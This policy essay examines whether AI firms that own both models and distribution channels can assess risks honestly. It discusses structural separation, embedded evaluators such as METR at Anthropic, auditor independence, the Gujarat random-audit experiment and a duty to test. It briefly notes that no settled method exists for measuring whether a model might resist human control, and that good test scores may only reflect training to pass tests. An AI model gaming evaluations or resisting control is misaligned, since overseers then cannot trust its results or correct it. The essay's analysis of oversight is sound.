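It is unclear how Khan's rule would apply to Google because the rule depends on who competes with whom. Publishers rely on Search for visitors, and AI Mode answers questions that might otherwise have led people to publishers' sites. Khan gives Search combined with Google's content-producing services as one example of what a full separation would forbid, so it might also forbid combining Search with AI answers. But the same would be true if Google bought the model from OpenAI. The rule would separate Search from AI answers, and Google could still develop models.

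### Rivals and strangers

Of the six reasons Khan gives for past separations, the one most relevant to honest risk assessment comes from banking. In 1987 a US Senate report warned that if a bank and a commercial business had the same owner, the bank might lend according to its parent's strategy instead of the borrower's merits. A safety team at an integrated firm is in a similar position when the firm has already announced a launch. The comparison favours separation, although a bank loses its own money when it lends badly, while an AI firm may not bear the losses from a poor risk assessment.

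Another of Khan's reasons is that a ban on common ownership is easy to enforce. Narechania and Sitaraman likewise argue that a company breaks the rule by entering a forbidden line of business, so officials don't have to monitor its behaviour. This is attractive, given how slowly the European Commission's case on TikTok's rabbit holes has moved. But after a split, somebody still has to write the risk assessment, and officials still have to judge it.

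Khan also worries that a company will use protected profits from one market to finance its entry into another. But such profits can also allow more time for risk assessment. Google can use its search profits to cover the cost of delaying a launch, while a separate developer that is running out of money may have to release its model on time.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that changing the structure of the market can reduce harms such as bias. One of their examples is a police force that uses a biased facial recognition system because an integrated company has driven out the alternatives. With more suppliers, the police could choose a better system. But they might not, since the people the system wrongly identifies are not the ones buying it. Competition helps more in another of their examples, a hospital choosing cancer software, because the hospital wants accurate diagnoses. Narechania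 and Sitaraman see structural rules as an addition to direct regulation, and they don't claim that competition is sure to fix such harms.

A neutrality rule could interfere with safety. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft lets a developer act against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents. It is less clear whether a developer could refuse to supply a legal but worrying product, such as a companion chatbot aimed at lonely teenagers. If the developer sold a companion of its own, a court would have to decide whether the refusal was reasonable. The draft would require developers to publish their policies on refusing service, so the court could at least compare the refusal with the policy. But the rule covers access to models, so it would not have limited X's power over Grok's image button, which came from owning the network.

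Access also affects how well companies can check each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had been comparing with its own models on coding, writing and safety, according to Brookings. Anthropic told *Wired* that it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A law protecting such access would help outsiders compare risk assessments without requiring any company to sell a business.

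### The case for leaving firms whole

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, argues that authorities shouldn't presume integration is harmful, because a single owner can make products work together better and avoids adding two profit margins to one price. ICLE also thinks the market is too unsettled for firm rules. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. Meta AI had less than 1% in January, despite the enormous number of people who use Meta's apps. That share is hard to reconcile with the billion monthly users Meta claims for its assistant, but traffic statistics may largely miss people who use it inside WhatsApp.

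The fact that the market is still changing is a stronger objection to separating development from distribution than the extra profit margin a split would add. American regulators had to redraw the line between telephone service and data processing because their first attempt didn't work. Khan accepts that such lines will have to be redrawn again and proposes a review every two or three years, but a review wouldn't easily reverse the sale of a business.

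*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) defends partnerships between platforms and independent developers as a sensible division of labour. Microsoft had money and data centres, OpenAI knew how to build models, and OpenAI might still be little known without Microsoft. The partnership has also become looser. OpenAI first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, then in January 2025 agreed to give Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing capacity, and by October it had dropped that commitment too.

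Barnett's evidence weakens one argument against separation, because it shows separate companies getting many of the benefits of integration by contract. It also weakens the case for separation, because two companies that a government has separated could use contracts to imitate the economics of an integrated firm. Barnett notes that Microsoft's contracts with distributors in the 1990s, which helped its browser defeat Netscape, arguably did this.

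### Taking Gemini out of Google

Suppose a government splits Google into a search company and a model company, and the search company buys Gemini for AI Mode. The search company would have to assess AI Mode under the DSA, while the model company would assess Gemini under the AI Act. Neither law clearly requires a joint test, and the split wouldn't change that. Today one chief executive can order a joint test, but after the split the companies' contract would have to specify who runs it, who pays, and who sees the results. The EU's AI Office would still supervise AI Mode as part of a designated service.

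A good assessment would also need data from both companies. For example, one AI summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. To find the cause, engineers would need the question, the web pages the search engine picked, the summary, and perhaps what the person did next. The model company would see the first three if it ran the model itself, but the search company would have the complaints and later searches. The search company, in turn, would need the model's test results and a warning whenever an update changed the model's behaviour.

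People's questions about cancer are very private, so letting two companies exchange them freely would create a new risk. But a law to stop the search company from favouring its former partner might forbid the exchange altogether. Legislators could allow it only for safety work and with names removed, but someone would have to check that the model company wasn't using the data to improve its products. Khan's doubts about firewalls also apply to this restriction.

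A split would let the search company refuse a new version of Gemini if it had an alternative, such as another developer's model or the old version. The contract between the two companies should require the model company to keep the old version running for, say, six months after each update. Otherwise the model company could retire the old version on launch day, and a search company with no other model ready would have to accept the new one or switch AI Mode off.

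Whether the search company would test a new version carefully depends largely on money. In the earlier illustration, a delay cost the integrated firm 60, and the cost of the test added 10 to the exposure it needed before testing paid. If the search company receives a share *r* of the launch's value and expects to pay *E* if the launch turns out to be harmful, testing pays only if

*E* > 60*r* + 10

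| Search company's share of the launch's value | Exposure needed before testing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 20% | 22 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 100% (the integrated firm) | 70 |

If the search company expects to pay 40, it tests as long as its share is below half. If the contract moves half of that liability to the model company, the search company expects to pay only 20 and tests only if its share is below a sixth. Barnett puts Microsoft's reported share of OpenAI's profits at 20% through 2030, up to a cap (other reports describe it as a share of revenue). A share of that size would stop the test in the second case. If the two companies divided both the launch's value and the liability in the same proportions, neither would test at any share, even if they also split the cost of testing, because each would have a smaller version of the integrated firm's incentives.

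Banning revenue sharing wouldn't solve this, because the search company sells advertisements next to the answers and would gain from a quick launch whatever it had agreed with the model company. The split would improve the search company's risk assessment only if that company kept most of the liability, got the data it needed, and had another model it could use instead. Risk assessment alone is therefore a weak reason to break up a company, though it could strengthen a case already based on competition.

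A split can also leave both businesses with the same owners, because when a company spins off a business, its shareholders usually end up with shares in both. Musk controls SpaceX, so an ordinary spin-off of X could leave him in control of both the network and the model unless the law also forbade common control.

### When the chatbot is the channel

A government splitting up Google would have to assign the Gemini app to one of the resulting companies. If the app went to the model company, that company would own both a leading model and a mass distribution channel, so the split would have created a new integrated firm.

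ChatGPT raises the same difficulty, even though there is no search engine to detach. Khan's rule applies to platforms that other businesses depend on, and some businesses now depend on ChatGPT. Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow offer apps inside it, and Walmart sells goods through it. OpenAI might therefore have to stay out of travel booking or retail, but it could keep its models, since model suppliers don't currently depend on ChatGPT to reach users.

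Legislators could instead forbid developers to own any app above a certain size. Under the DSA's user threshold, OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT legally but would have had to sell it once it passed the threshold. The few buyers with enough money might already own a large distribution channel or an AI model. A developer approaching the threshold would also have a reason to undercount its users.

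American courts have asked whether customers want to choose two products separately when deciding whether a company has combined them or made a single product. Customers for programming tools apparently do, since Windsurf offers more than 20 models. Most ChatGPT users probably don't think of the model as a separate product. The safeguards are also split between the model and the app. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, while age checks, memory settings and the instructions sent with each conversation belong to the app. If different companies owned the model and the app, a teenager's safety could depend on how well their safeguards worked together.

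### Google and WhatsApp in 2026

American courts have so far declined to break up Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Among other remedies, the government proposed a sale of the Chrome browser and a broad ban on favouring Gemini within it. Mehta rejected both in September 2025, writing that the court would "not hobble Google's competitiveness" when its rivals were free to promote their own AI, as ICLE recounts. He did forbid exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app, so Google can't pay a phone maker to shut out other assistants, but it can still put Gemini in its own products.

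Google can also still share search advertising revenue with Apple and others, but in July government lawyers asked the appeals court to reverse the decision allowing this, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want a ban on paying for default placement, while Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

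In a separate case about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026 to order a sale and imposed rules on Google's conduct instead. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges have now found Google broke the law but left it with the means to do so again. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

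The search remedies deal with contracts, defaults and access to data. Mehta considered privacy and security because Google must share some search data with competitors, but the remedies don't require Google to show that anyone has tested how Gemini behaves inside Search.

The WhatsApp cases began in July 2025, when Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta for building its AI assistant into the app. Users couldn't remove the assistant from the search bar. The authority later expanded the investigation to cover Meta's new business terms, which barred companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms. Brazil's authority also suspended them. The European Commission opened its own case and, in early 2026, warned Meta that it might order the company to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp. Meta argued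 that WhatsApp's business service wasn't meant for such chatbots and that supporting them would take substantial resources.

To win its case over the built-in assistant, the Italian authority must show that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users can't get one product without the other, and that this bundling could exclude rivals. It doesn't need evidence about how carefully Meta tested the assistant before putting it on teenagers' phones. The authority also looked at whether Meta trains its models on users' conversations, but mainly because the data could give Meta an advantage over rivals.

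Opening WhatsApp to rival assistants would still affect risk assessment. Some of the assistants seeking access come from small providers such as Luzia and Zapia, which probably have fewer people to test their products than Meta does. If Meta could refuse an assistant on safety grounds, it would have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of its rivals' products and play down those of its own.

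## Can an integrated firm's assessment be made independent?

Courts have so far not broken up Google, and no government has made Meta or SpaceX give up either its network or its models. For now, the way to make these firms' assessments more honest is to change who does them. A company can give the work to a unit that reports to its board, invite outsiders to do it, or accept an auditor appointed by someone else, and a regulator can run its own tests. Each successive option makes the assessor more independent of the people who want to launch the product, but usually also reduces the assessor's contact with the people who know how it works.

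Making an assessment more independent of the firm helps with some faults more than others. The firm may not have looked for a danger, may have found it and not disclosed it, or may have looked properly and reached the wrong conclusion. Requiring the firm to publish its results doesn't address the first fault, because a test that was never run has no results to publish.

### A risk unit that reports to the board

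In banks and many other large companies, internal auditors report to a committee of the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how AI developers could do the same. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in the paper that people have paid much more attention to outside evaluations and safety frameworks than to how a developer should check itself.

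An internal unit is best at getting a firm to look for risks. Its staff can read the test plan before testing starts, and they know which team is short of time. In the picture-button example, they could insist on tests with photographs of real people and on testing the model and the recommendation system together. An outsider would rarely hear about the plan early enough to object.

The unit does less to prevent concealment, because it reports its findings to the board, which decides what everyone else learns. A company can also weaken the unit without ordering anyone to change a finding. It can freeze the unit's hiring, ask for a review three days before launch, or fill the unit with people who hope to move to a product team next year. Openreach had a similar problem when BT kept control of its budget. Fixing the unit's budget a year ahead and barring staff from moving straight to product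 jobs would help, but not much if the directors also want the launch. At SpaceX, which Musk controls, a committee that blocked a Grok feature might soon be disbanded.

### Employees who speak up

Legal protection for whistleblowers helps mainly when a firm conceals what it knows. If testers often beat the filter and the published assessment mentions only "robust safeguards", several people at the company know that it is misleading. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Much of what the public knows about Meta's research on teenagers came from Frances Haugen, who left the company in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents.

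*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

Most employees of AI companies have a financial reason to stay quiet. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Even without such terms, employees whose shares may be worth millions after a stock market listing could lose money if a scandal lowered the value of those shares.

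Whistleblowers also can't reveal the result of a test that nobody ran, and a company that fears leaks may run fewer tests or show the results to fewer people. California's whistleblower protection is for reports of catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't cover an X employee worried about sexualised images, though other laws might.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator with good access can help with all three faults. It can see whether the company looked for risks, publish what the company left out, and catch honest mistakes by using different methods. Anthropic, the least integrated of the large developers, has gone furthest in trying this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in a September essay to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Ball (2026), in *Dario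 Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, so a worried employee can raise concerns with an outsider without going to the press.

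METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had broader redaction rights in METR's November study of AI-accelerated research. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though they still can't check the conclusion.

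Some secrecy is reasonable, because every evaluator with deep access is another place from which a developer's secrets could leak. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove those officials.

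METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports partly address this criticism, since friendship evidently didn't prevent them. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious weakness. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need continued access. An evaluator in that position might soften a borderline finding this year to get more access next year, and could sincerely believe this was good for safety.

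Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The DSA bars an auditor that has recently sold related services to the platform. That kind of rule wouldn't cover a large customer like Accenture, even though a customer that has built its business around a product has a reason not to find it dangerous.

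### Six companies, six auditors

The integrated firms are about to try something similar. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December the companies accepted dates. A Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the White House's account of them:

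- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The company hires the auditor, so it presumably also chooses and pays it. The White House's account doesn't say whether the auditor may publish anything. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the accord legal force.

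The scope of the controls may matter more than the missing penalties. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a serious risk, but one that comes from the model rather than its distribution. An auditor could check those controls thoroughly at SpaceX without examining what happens when X puts an editing button on every photograph. Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI each own their models and a mass channel for them, but nothing in the announced dates requires anyone to examine a model and its distribution together.

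Auditors also need independent criteria. The first auditors under the DSA lacked them and often used the platforms' own. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to prevent the same problem in AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants third-party auditing of frontier AI to become "effective and universal". Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

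*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published with the launch, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. It calls for auditors to examine not only released products but also the models a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It also sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels justify more confidence in the findings, and the paper recommends the lowest as a baseline for all frontier AI. Grading audits this way would make it harder for a company to present a week of interviews as a full investigation. But the levels describe the strength of the evidence, and a company could still seek out a lenient auditor at any level.

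Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Even an honest, well-paid auditor would struggle, because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could prove false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test may show only that training taught the model to do well on tests.

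In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making parts of Anthropic's voluntary practice compulsory. Its outline for a law has five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The first three bear directly on honest assessment. A legal requirement would stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access altogether, but a developer that could still replace one evaluator with another would keep much of the power that worries Gyges. The law would have to specify who appoints the evaluator, who pays and who decides what to redact.

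### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company can't choose its auditor comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the water and air, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But some audits sold for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some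 auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The researchers used all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and assigned 233 at random to a new one with four parts:

1. A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average.
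3. Engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, and these show how far the auditors' reports were from the truth.

| | Old system | New system |
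|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors tended to report figures slightly below the limit, presumably because much lower ones might look suspicious.

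The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it audited under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But the new system didn't end misreporting, since auditors still reported pollution just under the limit at far too many plants.

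The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the readings). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off as a penalty.

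The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. With higher pay alone, a plant could still offer a bribe. With repeat measurements alone, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. With random assignment alone, an auditor paid too little to cover the cost of measuring would still make up the numbers. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers didn't assign it at random.

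### From chimneys to chatbots

Many AI audits could use the same kind of repeat measurement. If an auditor reports that a picture filter stops 97.5% of abusive requests, a second team can draw a fresh sample of requests and count how many get through. The team needs a frozen copy of the model from the time of the audit, because the company may have updated the filter since. A regulator that collects ratings from many firms could also look for the Gujarat pattern, an improbably high number of results just on the safe side of a threshold.

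Repeat measurements deter cheating less when there are few things to repeat. Suppose an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a second check. The chance that at least one gets checked is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

An AI auditor that signs one report a year would face only a 20% chance of being checked if officials checked whole reports. Officials should therefore repeat individual tests or check a much larger share of reports.

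The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more volunteered than the new system could use. For AI, Fortune (2026) reported at AVERI's launch that finding enough qualified auditors would be one of the main difficulties. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model, drawing one at random keeps a developer from choosing its auditor, but the developer could still stay on good terms with all three, for example by hiring their staff, buying consulting from them or using their research. Pooling the fees would still help, because no single developer could then cut an auditor's income.

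For harms that nobody can measure reliably, such as a model's readiness to resist human control, a repeat test could reproduce the original mistake. Paying for accuracy would do harm if it rewarded two teams for agreeing with each other. Gujarat's system addressed auditors who didn't measure or who lied. It didn't need to address honest mistakes, because a chemist with the right equipment can measure sulphur dioxide reliably.

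The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished the worst plants. X admitted in its 2025 risk report that it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity, then launched the edit button anyway. A truthful auditor wouldn't have changed that unless someone acted on the auditor's findings.

### A public board for credit ratings

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings. Senator Al Franken wanted to stop banks from choosing who rated their mortgage securities and other complex products. According to HousingWire, a bank would have submitted each new product to a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the board would have randomly picked the agency for the first rating. The bank could still have bought further ratings, but only in addition to that one.

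The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35, but it then lost most of its force in negotiations with the House of Representatives. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the final law required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better. GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment* reported that the industry was objecting even to this version.

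The SEC's staff delivered their report in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, they considered several options: assigning agencies, strengthening an existing programme that gives rival agencies the data behind a rating, or changing how agencies earn their fees. The staff recommended only that supporters and critics discuss all of them at a roundtable. The SEC held it in May 2013 and never created the board. The law required the SEC to act unless it judged that an exception applied, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) shows that the staff preferred to gather more evidence before making that judgement.

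Opponents reasonably argued that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that an agency sure of its share of the work might have less reason to do it well. The PPI, a think tank, doubted that the board would work and noted that Franken claimed "no pride in authorship" of the design. The Gujarat experiment suggests that repeat measurements and pay for accuracy could keep agencies diligent, but its results were published only in 2013. Ratings would also have taken longer to check than factory chimneys, because a default can take years.

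The table compares these arrangements with the DSA's.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's own funders | METR, with some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Not announced |
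| DSA auditors | The platform | The platform | The platform, with cuts |
| Gujarat's new system | A random draw | A central pool | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| Franken's board, as proposed | A random draw | The issuer | The rating agency |

Every arrangement now in use for AI or platforms lets the company choose its assessor. Congress's experience suggests this may be hard to change because the companies know exactly what they would lose, while most of the public, which would benefit, has never heard of the rule. An AI law could avoid one weakness of the Franken compromise by setting a date when assessors begin to be assigned, with no exception for finding a better alternative.

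### When the regulator does the testing

A regulator can go further and run the tests itself. Because it has no product to launch or client to please, it can look for risks that a firm has avoided investigating or has found but not disclosed. If it designs its own tests, it may also catch the firm's honest mistakes. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand access to AI systems and appoint experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several leading models before release, but under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline or allow only a few days for testing.

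Government inspections can also fail. Gujarat's High Court created the audit system because the regulator's own inspections had failed to enforce the limits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, found that doubling the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants only slightly improved compliance. The inspectors had already been visiting the worst offenders, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme cases. An AI regulator with twenty testers would probably do better to have them investigate complaints, whistleblowers' reports and suspicious ratings than to spread them evenly over every launch.

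Regulators face commercial pressure in other ways too. Developers can pay a good tester several times a government salary, and an official who hopes for such a job may not want to antagonize them. Governments also want data centres and investment, and the United States has pressured European regulators over their treatment of American platforms. A regulator that has approved a product also has a reason not to find dangers in it later, because it would have to admit that it missed them.

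### A duty to test comes first

The economic theory suggests introducing these measures in a particular order. In the earlier illustration, an integrated firm had a small reason to test its picture button because the test would also find ordinary bugs. A penalty for hiding bad results led it to cancel the test. The table adds to that example an expected penalty of €2 million for skipping a required test. It shows the firm's expected profits in millions of euros, with its best choice in bold.

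| | No rules | Penalty for hiding only | Duty to test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | 296 | **296** | 294 | 294 |
| Test, and hide a bad result | **297** | 294 | **297** | 294 |
| Test, and report a bad result | 295 | 295 | 295 | **295** |

The firm tests and reports only if it faces both a duty to test and a penalty for concealment. If a government can pass only one of these rules this year, the duty to test is the better start. The firm would still hide a bad result, but a whistleblower, an embedded evaluator or an inspector could find it. With only a penalty for concealment, the firm would not test, so there would be no result to find. The duty also requires a smaller expected penalty in this example, 2 compared with 30 for concealment.

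The rule is cheap partly because the example assumes a test is either run or not. A real firm could run a weak test, so the rule has to name the tests, set a minimum effort and require the firm to test the model together with the product that will distribute it. Someone then has to repeat a sample of the tests to check the results, and assigned auditors would be most useful for this.

A firm that faces a serious loss from a dangerous launch needs less policing, provided that the loss grows with its reach. Let *n* be a firm's reach compared with that of the separate developer in the illustration. Delay costs 20*n*, and the test adds 10 to the exposure a firm needs before testing pays. If the firm expects to pay 40 for a dangerous launch however many people it reaches, it tests only while

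40 > 20*n* + 10

so it stops testing once its reach is more than one and a half times the developer's. If it instead expects to pay 40*n*, it tests at any reach above half the developer's. At three times the reach, it would expect to pay 120, well above the 70 at which testing pays.

Damages for each person whose picture a user alters would work this way, as would fines that rise with the number of people exposed. Even well-designed liability fails when the harm exceeds the company's total assets, as it could if a model helped someone release a pathogen. For such risks, wider distribution raises the profit from launching but not the amount a court could collect, so the incentive to assess them has to come almost entirely from the duty to test.
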